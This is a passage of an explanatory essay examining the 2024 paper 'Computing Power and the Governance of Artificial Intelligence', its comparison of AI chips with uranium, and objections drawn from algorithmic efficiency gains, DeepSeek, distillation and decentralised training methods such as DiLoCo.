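# Is compute the new fissile material? Objections to the compute-governance analogy, and the replies

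## What the 2024 paper claimed, and how far AI chips resemble uranium

Compute governance means overseeing artificial intelligence through the computing power, or "compute", that developers need to train and run AI models. A government might keep a register of the most powerful chips, ban their sale to certain buyers, or require companies to report their largest training runs. In February 2024, 19 authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a range of universities and institutes made the case for this approach at length. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argued that compute is easier to govern than anything else that goes into AI, and compared it with uranium in an appendix.

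Nuclear comparisons were common by then and have become more so. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, writes that the comparison of AI to nuclear weapons appears to have become the dominant analogy in public debate. The appendix makes a narrower comparison, between the physical inputs, to see whether decades of tracking uranium hold any lessons for tracking chips.

### How uranium becomes bomb material

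Mills turn mined uranium ore into a concentrate called yellowcake. Yellowcake can't be used in a bomb because only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the slightly lighter form that readily sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for most power reactors and to around 90% for a weapon. Weapons can also use plutonium, which forms inside reactors and is extracted from spent fuel at reprocessing plants. Highly enriched uranium and plutonium are the main fissile materials, meaning materials that can sustain a chain reaction.

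Enrichment is the hard step because uranium-235 is chemically almost identical to uranium-238 and only about 1% lighter. Operators turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges. Each centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 very slightly, so a useful plant needs thousands of them linked together. The number and quality of a state's centrifuges therefore largely determine its "breakout time", the minimum time it needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

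Much of the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, resembles auditing. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declarations with what they find on site. They also put seals and cameras on stores and equipment, and investigate discrepancies. They hope to notice a diversion before the breakout time has run out.

### The four properties

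Sastry and colleagues start with the importance of compute. The compute behind notable AI systems had doubled about every six months for 13 years, a 350-million-fold increase. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers made up the difference by buying more chips and linking them into larger clusters. Developers had good reason to spend the money, because research on "scaling laws" had found that a model's errors on its training task fall smoothly as compute, data and model size go up.

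Something can matter a great deal and still be ungovernable, so the paper's case rests on four further properties of compute.

Detectability is how easily outsiders can notice large-scale AI computing. One of the paper's examples is an Amazon supercomputer with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A standard system of eight such chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 2,500 of those systems draw over 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A machine like that sits in a building the size of several football fields, with permits and a large power supply, and most such buildings show up on satellite images. The authors also note that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that satellite images don't show whether the computers are training a language model or doing something else.

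Excludability is how easily someone can keep others from using a resource. To use an AI chip (a high-end data-centre chip made for AI work), a developer must own it or rent time on it, and whoever holds the chip can cut a user off, if necessary by unplugging it. Chips are also rivalrous, meaning that nobody else can use the capacity one customer is using.

Quantifiability is how easily people can measure, report and check a resource. Inspectors can count chips, and each model of chip has a known speed, memory and bandwidth. Developers can also measure an AI model by adding up the arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which some rule applies.

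The last property is supply chain concentration, which strengthens the other three. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML builds these machines. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. New competitors can't appear quickly, because the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

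Sastry and colleagues grade compute against the other things that go into an AI model, and against the finished model:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

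The grades are the authors' judgements, but the reasons for them are easy to follow. A company can keep its data and algorithms secret for a while, but once they are public, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, so both score below compute on excludability. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Talent has no good unit of measurement (citation counts favour older researchers and vary between fields), and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state can control where researchers work and what they think about.

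The authors say these properties would let governments see who is building what, steer computing power towards beneficial projects, and enforce rules. Some of the mechanisms they sketch are openly borrowed from nuclear controls. In one, AI chips would start a very large job only after several parties had each approved it with a cryptographic signature, much as "permissive action links" on nuclear weapons require more than one authorised person to unlock them.

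### What the appendix compares

Appendix A, "The Compute-Uranium Analogy", compares producing enriched uranium with producing a trained model. Mining and milling uranium into yellowcake corresponds to fabricating chips. Enriching the yellowcake into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium corresponds to using the chips to train a model below or above some level of capability. Every stage is slow, difficult and expensive, and outsiders could in principle monitor it. Sastry and colleagues suggest that chips might be safeguarded as uranium is, with unique identification numbers, tamper-proofing, inspections and satellite surveillance from the factory to the data centre.

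The 2024 paper argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear goods in one respect, the number of manufacturers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries that agree on rules for nuclear trade, controls a list of dual-use goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in the chip supply chain have only one.

Sastry and colleagues call the analogy "imperfect" but "encouraging", because few states have acquired the bomb and, when they wrote, nearly 80 years had passed without an act of nuclear terrorism. Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, counts nine nuclear-armed states and credits a robust nonproliferation regime with holding the number there. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts that the US defence secretary Robert McNamara thought eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973, including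 Sweden, Australia and Japan. Of those eight, only China, India and Israel have it today. Sastry and colleagues say only that the regime "likely" deserves some of the credit, and they note that North Korea got round it. They still call the regime a "proof of concept" for governing a sought-after dual-use technology globally.

The uranium analogy in Appendix A plays a fairly modest role. The paper's argument rests on the four properties, and the facts behind them don't depend on the analogy. TSMC would still make most of the chips without it, and a large data centre would still need megawatts of power. Uranium shows only that governing a technology of this kind has been possible once. Many differences between chips and uranium therefore leave the argument intact. A difference damages it only if it weakens one of the properties or shows that the nuclear success depended on something AI lacks.

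Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reaches a compatible view from a review of 43 works. Writers use the nuclear precedent to find concepts, learn from failures and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and none of these uses requires the technologies to be closely alike. But some proposals rely more heavily on the precedent than Appendix A does. One is "Chips for Peace", which Cullen O'Keefe, a co-author of the 2024 paper, later modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". As Hatz describes it, participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs to states outside the arrangement. This later plan should not be read into the 2024 paper. The paper has 19 authors, and a note under its abstract warns that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

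### Chips are closer to centrifuges

The first difficulty is that a chip is the machine that does the processing, not the material being processed. Sastry and colleagues make this point in a footnote, where they compare a working AI chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant, with data as the material going through the machine.

This correction helps them more than it hurts. Nonproliferation policy has concentrated on enrichment capacity because the machines determine the breakout time, and a similar calculation works for chips. By the paper's figures, an H100 performs at most 990 trillion operations a second, and a developer might get 30% of that in practice. At this rate, the 20,000-chip Amazon machine would need about 39 days to match the estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and about 195 days to reach 10²⁶. A regulator who knows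 the size of a cluster can therefore calculate how soon its owner could cross a given threshold. The calculation goes out of date faster than the nuclear one, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling.

Enriched uranium and trained models differ more than the machines that produce them. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can copy and run it, but nobody can copy enriched uranium. Appendix A names the release of weights as the other significant limit, and Gibbons quotes two experts who also find nothing comparable in nuclear weapons.

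### Chips give off no radiation

Nuclear material is radioactive, so customs officers can screen cargo for it, but a crate of AI chips looks like any other crate of electronics. The appendix also concedes this, and adds that many nuclear inspections depend on matching radioactive emissions to the known properties of uranium and plutonium, a technique with no counterpart for chips.

The loss is greater at the border than elsewhere. By detectability, the paper means that of tens of thousands of chips running together, and a cluster that large can be detected by its power supply and bulk. To track a few hundred chips in a lorry, a regulator would have to rely on serial numbers, sales records and visits, all of which work less well against someone who is lying.

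Visits can also reveal secrets, which helped make nuclear inspections hard to agree on. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the test-ban talks of early 1963. Seismographs could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so a complete ban needed on-site inspections. Moscow offered three a year and Washington wanted seven, and they disagreed partly because every inspection was also a chance to spy. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Daley grants that data centres and their power sources are visible, and that an agreement could oblige operators to hand over logs of how they used their chips. But he worries that each additional check may also reveal something strategically valuable.

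Sastry and colleagues anticipated this. They warn that an inspector sent to count chips might learn other secrets, and that current techniques for monitoring what the chips are doing are probably too intrusive for rival states to accept. For a solution they again draw on nuclear arms control, where "information barriers" show an inspector just enough about a warhead to confirm that it complies with an agreement. The equivalent for AI would be hardware that reports whether a computation obeyed the rules and discloses nothing else. The paper presents such hardware as a hope and a topic for research.

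### Chips have too many uses

Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, who write on technology and security policy, criticize the nuclear comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Their first objection is that AI is useful nearly everywhere, while nuclear technology has one overwhelmingly important geopolitical application, the bomb, and supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. They expect AI to be used most often for commercial work and for military tasks other than weapons, such as decision support.

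In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept that AI and nuclear technology both need finite physical inputs, and count this as the one fortunate similarity for anyone hoping to control them. But inspectors can distinguish civilian from military nuclear work, they argue, because a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium. The distinction is slightly less clear than they suggest, since France reprocesses spent fuel for civil use. AI offers no such distinction, because a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

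Chips also differ from uranium in how much their supervision can intrude on users. A state can guard its uranium closely without monitoring the people who use the electricity it generates. But people use chips directly for many purposes, so supervising chips closely can involve monitoring whatever those people are doing.

The 2024 paper acknowledges that enriched uranium has a narrower set of possible uses than a capable model, and it spends several pages on the threat that monitoring poses to privacy and trade secrets. In response, it proposes narrow controls that exclude consumer hardware and monitor only industrial-scale computing. It estimates that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

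A 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, answers the same worry with a different precedent. It defends Plan A, a proposed US-Chinese agreement on AI, and compares its chip rules with American rules on controlled medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, which is a nuisance for doctors and patients but has not produced a police state. The essay argues that AI chips should be easier to regulate because fewer factories make them and an H100, which costs $40,000, can't be mistaken for a laptop part.

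This is a good answer to the charge that chip controls would burden everyone with a computer, but it doesn't separate peaceful uses from harmful ones. A regulator could know the location of every AI chip in the world and still not know what a given job was for. The paper relies on the quantity of compute instead, on the theory that the largest training runs produce the most capable models, which are the ones most worth checking. It calls training compute only a high-level proxy for capability, though, and notes that AlphaFold 2 beat human experts at predicting protein structures with less than a hundredth of GPT-4's compute. Compute is still quantifiable, as uranium is, but the amount used is weaker evidence of intent than an enrichment level.

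### The concentration may not last

Kahn and Horowitz also deny that any input to AI can be withheld from others as effectively as enriched uranium. They don't dispute the facts about TSMC, ASML and Nvidia but regard them as temporary, because Chinese companies have every economic reason to catch up and expertise slightly behind the leading edge is already spreading fast. They describe the nonproliferation regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody else can get.

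This objection challenges one of the four properties, so it is more serious for the paper than anything about radiation. The comparison of 6 to 59 manufacturers with one describes a single point in time and doesn't show how long there will be only one. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the supply chain could change and that a country cut off from it has a stronger incentive to build its own, though they think this would be "incredibly challenging". They also suggest that compute controls may affect when and to whom a capability spreads more than whether it spreads. Kahn and Horowitz similarly accept that export controls gain some time. The two sides differ mainly over how much time, and whether "nonproliferation" is a fair name for this delay.

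### The value of AI rises by degrees

A country either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't, and even an old, crude one changes its standing at once. Kahn and Horowitz point to the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a sign of how much the first bomb matters. They argue that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, whose benefits depend on how good the technology is and how well people use it. Klyman and Piliero add that AI's advantages don't plateau.

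Appendix A does not address this point, and the four properties don't depend on it, since a data centre is equally visible whether the value of its output rises gradually or jumps at a threshold. The paper comes closest when it distinguishes absolute from relative capability. Any fixed level of capability gets cheaper to reach, but so long as more compute keeps producing better models, only a few actors can afford the best ones, and regulators can reach those few through their compute. But the objection does leave chip regulation without a clear definition of success, because a regulator would be managing a gap between leaders and followers, whereas nuclear inspectors are trying to prevent a particular event.

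Kahn and Horowitz make one exception for superintelligence, a concept they consider ambiguous and unproven. If anyone built it, it might give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage. AI would then have a threshold like the bomb's, but a nuclear-style agreement would be harder to reach. According to one of the studies that Hatz reviews, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Daley, who calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic", thinks the United States and China might accept some mutual monitoring if neither expected a small lead to become permanent. If a lead could become permanent, the leading country would have little reason to sign an agreement, though the other might still welcome monitoring.

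## DeepSeek and the falling amount of compute needed for a given capability

Physics sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb. Better designs need somewhat less, but the IAEA still bases its planning on 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. AI models have no comparable fixed compute requirement, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. A threshold that catches every dangerous model this year may therefore miss some next year. If FLOP counts stop measuring danger, the quantifiability of compute is much less useful than the 2024 paper supposed.

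This objection became front-page news in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. On some tests, R1 came close to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates R1's training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and speculatively puts o1's at 4 × 10²⁵, so DeepSeek may have used a tenth as much compute as OpenAI.

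R1 also shows how a fixed compute threshold can go wrong. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. By Epoch's estimate, R1 falls below that threshold, while GPT-4, an older and weaker model, is above it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, criticizes the threshold for staying fixed while frontier training runs keep growing. As they grow, the threshold will also have the opposite problem of covering more and more models that are far from the frontier.

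Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) treats the episode as a failure of American policy. It argues that the controls, which were meant to slow Chinese AI, made chips scarce and so pushed Chinese engineers towards efficient methods that Americans with enormous clusters had less reason to look for.

Lennart Heim, a lead author on the 2024 paper, and Sihao Huang replied within days in the newsletter ChinaTalk. They accepted that DeepSeek's progress was real but thought it too early to call the controls a failure, since effective restrictions had begun only in October 2023. DeepSeek had trained V3, the model underneath R1, on about 2,000 H800s. Nvidia had designed the H800 to get around the first version of the rules, and it was about as good as the H100 for training V3. DeepSeek also had a cluster of 10,000 older chips, so its efficient methods may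 have come from experiments that only a company with many chips could run. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that the company's problem had always been the embargo on high-end chips, not money.

Heim and Ashley Lin argue in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) that if scarcity helped, startups with few chips would lead the field instead of the companies that had invested over $500 million in chips. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the controls made China stronger overall. It doesn't solve the measurement problem, because DeepSeek still got close to o1 with perhaps a tenth of the compute.

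### How fast the requirement falls

Published estimates of the yearly fall in compute needed for a given capability range from about 3-fold to 60-fold, partly because they measure different things. The low figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covers only the pre-training of language models from 2012 to 2023. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

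*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, examines newer models and a narrower question, which is how quickly the compute needed to match a given score falls once somebody has reached it. For each of a dozen score levels on a combined index of benchmarks, it draws a line through the models that set a new record for the least compute used to reach that level. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. Catching up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers already know the capability is achievable and can train on the leader's outputs.

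The 60-fold figure is uncertain. The separate lines range from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, and MIRI's full analysis leaves out the extra compute that recent models use while answering. Its overall estimate is lower, at 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. In a 2026 review of the literature, Epoch AI estimates about 10-fold for all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Epoch calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and suspects that much of the gain comes from better data, and that better algorithms contribute less than people assume.

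Suppose a capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today and a developer can use only 10²³, a hundredth as much. If the compute required falls by the same factor each year, the number of years until the developer can reach the capability is the logarithm of 100 divided by the logarithm of that factor.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
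| Epoch AI | All training compute, best guess | 10-fold | 2 years |
| MIRI, median | Catching up, 2023 to 2025 | 16-fold | 20 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up, 2023 to 2025 | 60-fold | Just over 13 months |

The trend reduces compute's detectability as well as its quantifiability, because a smaller training run needs a smaller building. On the 2024 paper's figures for the H100, 10,000 chips drawing nearly 13 megawatts would take about 39 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. A hundred chips could perform 10²³ operations in the same time on about 130 kilowatts, which is too little for a satellite to detect.

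Sastry and colleagues concede most of this. They write that compute becomes "somewhat less governable" each year, and they want regulators to review thresholds at least annually. But it isn't obvious whether regulators should raise or lower them. The threshold has to rise to keep tracking the frontier, but to keep tracking a particular dangerous capability it has to fall by a factor of 3, 10 or 60 every year, until it covers the small-scale users whom Sastry and colleagues promise to leave alone.

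### Why the largest spender can stay ahead

The authors' main reply is that compute still shows who is in front, even when it no longer shows who has passed a given point. They take the argument from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, which sets out a simple model:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Investment is the money a developer spends on training compute. Hardware price performance, f_h, determines how many operations that money buys. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, determines how well a model performs for a given number of operations, where performance is something directly measurable, such as the model's error on test data. Both improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

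Such improvements have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the largest, buys more performance. If a leader who trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and a follower who trains with 10²⁴ both adopt methods that are ten times as efficient, they can do what would previously have taken 10²⁷ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The follower is now closer to the leader's old level, but the leader still has a hundred times as much compute. In practice, leaders often widen this gap, because they raise their budgets faster than others and keep some of their discoveries secret.

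Heim and Huang applied the same reasoning to V3. The methods that let DeepSeek build it on 2,000 chips would let a company with a far larger cluster build something better. New capabilities, including dangerous ones, should therefore tend to appear first at a few companies, and a regulator can require those companies to test their models.

The argument holds only if extra performance is worth something. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer laboratory gains almost nothing from further progress on that task, and everyone else catches up. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling.

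It also fails where harm depends on an absolute level of capability. If a model is good enough to help an amateur make a pathogen, a better model elsewhere helps the victims only if somebody can use it to protect them. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this will always work, noting that even a very capable protein-predicting model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. For this kind of danger, the uranium comparison supports the objectors, since one crude bomb is dangerous however many better ones its owner's rivals have.

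### Cheap to discover, expensive to exploit

The example of the leader and the follower assumed that a new method reduces the compute both need by the same factor. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) find in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that it often doesn't. They first removed recent improvements from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Together, all the changes they tested reduced the compute needed at that size by less than a factor of ten.

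Gundlach and colleagues then trained two designs at a range of sizes: the transformer, which nearly all current language models use, and the LSTM, which it replaced after 2017. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extending these trends to the amounts of compute used in 2023, they attribute 88% of the total gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, both of which help more at larger scale.

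This supports the reply, because the biggest developers got the most out of the same ideas. But the study extrapolates a long way from experiments whose largest models had 29 million parameters, and it leaves out most gains from better data and everything since 2023. The finding is also more reassuring about hobbyists than about DeepSeek, because Gundlach and colleagues find gains in the thousands at 2023 budgets of around 10²² FLOP, and R1 took roughly 300 times that.

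Barnett (2025) concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, even though researchers need chips for the experiments that lead to better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* lists 36 innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 and estimates how much compute the original experiments used. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train its 2019 model, GPT-2, or on hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. The transformer came from experiments on one machine with eight older chips.

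The count probably overstates what small laboratories can do. It leaves out failed experiments and much of the later testing of whether ideas hold up at scale, and it gives a minor saving the same weight as the transformer. The compute used to develop innovations was also growing about 2.5-fold a year.

Barnett's result can be reconciled with Gundlach's. The transformer took little compute to invent, but it has produced the largest gains for those who could train it at the largest scale. A compute limit may therefore do little to stop a rival from finding or reading about a better method, but still prevent the rival from gaining as much from it as the leader does.

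### Copying the leader

A follower can also rely on the leader to do the expensive work. In an April 2026 essay, Epoch asks whether this could close a ten-fold compute gap. A gap of that size is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Epoch AI thinks a follower is unlikely to out-invent the leader, because richer companies can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Copying the leader's ideas helps, but the leader can copy back. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, favours the follower more clearly. Epoch guesses that it saves several-fold in compute across a broad range of tasks, and much more on some narrow ones. Distillation also needs little data. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained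 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

Distillation saves compute, but the resulting models are less capable. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks a ten-fold gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

Distillation makes the FLOP count less reliable, but it weakens the leader's position less. The student model's total normally omits the compute that went into the teacher model, so a modest figure can hide someone else's very large investment. But the student still needs a teacher, and a company can withhold its best model or choose its customers.

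How far Chinese developers have closed the gap depends heavily on the test. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6% for June, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. At the end of that month, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis added real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more questions that it keeps private to its index. On the new version, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 and ranks 12th, while Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65. Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), points out that the Kimi model ranked fourth on the old version. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible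 lag at up to nine months.

Qi thinks the harder tests exposed a difference that the older ones had missed, which seems plausible. Scores bunch together as models near a test's performance ceiling, and developers can train towards questions they have seen. The new results fit the paper's prediction that those with the most compute stay ahead, but they don't prove it, since one company's release schedule can change a ranking and nine months is a short time.

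### Compute that no training threshold counts

Reasoning models also get better when they use more compute at inference, when a finished model answers questions. A training threshold doesn't count this compute, so a developer could stay under it and still get better answers by running the model for longer on each question. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a ten-fold increase in pre-training compute, though it made answers much more expensive.

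In July 2024 Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made a broader case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes fast, so thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. Reasoning models such as o1, which OpenAI previewed that September, have strengthened her case.

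The case for controlling chips has been weakened less, because inference runs on chips too. Heim and Huang say that AI companies typically use 60% to 80% of their compute to serve models to users. They expect a chip shortage to hamper uses that need an enormous number of answers, such as mass surveillance, and to matter much less for a single user. MIRI's full analysis cites a study in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each, so a criminal would not need a data centre to make one.

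### Buying time

The fallback argument is that controls may determine when a capability spreads, even if they can't determine whether it does. Heim and Huang say that controls "buy valuable time", and Pilz and colleagues describe how to use it. Leading developers would tell governments what their new models can do. Governments could then have suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA, and developers could use the strongest models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

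The rates above give a rough idea of how much time there is before others can match a leading model. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about two years to match the leader's present model if the compute required falls 3-fold a year, one year if it falls 10-fold, and under seven months if it falls 60-fold. Passing a law or developing a vaccine can easily take longer than that.

Nuclear controls also work by causing delay, but a centrifuge doesn't become ten times as productive every year. Holding a country to a fixed number of centrifuges and a fixed stock of uranium therefore keeps its breakout time fairly steady, whereas the time a developer needs to reach a given capability with a fixed number of chips keeps shrinking.

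Some capabilities may favour attackers so heavily that extra months of preparation would help defenders little. Pilz and colleagues accept that compute oversight and better defences could both be inadequate if a model let individuals cause great harm. To prevent this, governments might need to halt particular lines of research before anyone builds such a model.

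## Training one model across many scattered sites

If developers could split a large training run among hundreds of small sites linked over the ordinary internet, inspectors would have no huge building with heavy power use to look for. Unlike DeepSeek's methods, which reduced the number of operations a model needs, splitting up a run mainly changes where the chips are. It therefore threatens detectability more than quantifiability.

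Ansari warns that frontier training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if the methods for splitting them across sites keep scaling. Ansari also cites a broader objection from Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic at best.

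Some developers hope for this outcome because they think a few companies and states already control too much of AI. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) repeats the 2024 paper's four properties and presents decentralised training as a direct attack on the bottleneck those properties create. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024), which describes an early model trained over the internet, suggests that community networks could one day have more compute than any centralised facility.

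### Why developers keep the chips together

To train a large model quickly, developers run many copies of it at once. Each copy processes a different batch of text and works out how its weights should change to reduce its errors. The chips then average these changes, and every copy applies the average before starting on the next batch. The chips have to update each other several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

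For a model with 10 billion parameters, or weights, one full set of changes comes to about 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits, at 2 bytes per parameter. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, puts the fastest links inside a cluster at 800 gigabits a second, so exchanging the changes once takes about a fifth of a second. Between scattered sites the speed can be as low as 200 megabits a second, and the same exchange then takes over 13 minutes.

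A training run can involve hundreds of thousands of these exchanges. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years to train this way over typical home connections.

### DiLoCo and its successors

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, in which the sites exchange changes far less often. Every site starts with the same weights and trains alone, on its own share of the data, for a fixed number of steps. It then subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The sites average these differences and use the average to update the shared model:

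Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_start, Δ)

M is the number of sites, θ_start is the weights they all began with, and θ_m is the weights site m ended up with. OuterOpt is the rule for applying the average difference, Δ. The simplest rule subtracts Δ from the starting weights, which gives the plain average of all the sites' models. DiLoCo's rule also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which produces a much better model.

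Sites training a 10-billion-parameter model together each send 20 gigabytes per exchange. If they exchange once every 500 steps rather than after every step, each site sends 20 gigabytes over those 500 steps instead of 10 terabytes.

The sites' models diverge between exchanges, which lowers quality somewhat. Epoch AI reports that waiting 500 steps between exchanges reduces quality only slightly, but the reduction grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight hurts quality about as much as cutting the training compute by a third. If that trend continued to 10,000 sites, the run would need about six times as many operations as a run in one place.

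DiLoCo reduces the total traffic but not the peak, because the sites still exchange all the weights at once. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times while training continues. The sites still have to synchronize, so one slow or broken site can delay all the others.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this last constraint in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Each group of chips sends its updates to a central synchroniser, which combines whatever has arrived and sends back the result. No group waits for another. Models of up to 9 billion parameters, trained on eight such groups, did about as well on tests as models trained in the ordinary way. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent breakdowns, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for standard training.

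Google has commercial reasons to want this method. It helps with the breakdowns that are routine in very large clusters, and it can combine old chips with new ones or use spare capacity in distant data centres. It still needs an organisation in charge, because somebody has to run the synchroniser.

### One company's data centres, or everybody's chips

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policy debates often confuse two uses of multi-site training methods. In what they call distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant data centres. In decentralised training, a community supplies the chips and nobody has central control.

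Distributed training is already normal at the frontier. OpenAI used several data centres to train GPT-4.5, and Google did the same for Gemini 1.5. They did so mainly because it is hard to obtain enough electricity in one place. Kryś and colleagues say the largest runs need well over 100 megawatts and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Training across distant sites can be nearly as fast as training at one. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96% of the speed it had achieved in one.

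Spreading training across many sites does little to hide a frontier run. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. A site drawing even one gigawatt would use 40 times as much power as the 2024 paper's 20,000-chip Amazon machine. A regulator might not know that the sites were training the same model, but it could ask whoever owned them.

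Decentralised training is the main threat to detectability, because each site can be small and no single company needs to know about all of them. It also threatens what Kryś and colleagues call "shutdownability". Even a model whose weights are public normally needs a data centre to run at large scale, and a government can order a data centre to stop. It would have nobody to give that order to in a peer-to-peer network with no central server. As of July 2025, when Kryś and colleagues wrote, no training network was fully decentralised, though some developers were aiming for it.

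Uranium enrichment has no close equivalent to training one model across many sites. A state could divide enrichment among several secret plants, but it would have to move radioactive material between them, whereas sites that train a model together exchange only data.

Kryś and colleagues don't take a position on whether decentralisation is good or bad overall. It could make power over AI less concentrated and let people contribute private data to a model without handing the data to anyone. If decentralised models stay far enough behind the frontier for defences to keep up, they think governments may not need to intervene.

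### The largest public run

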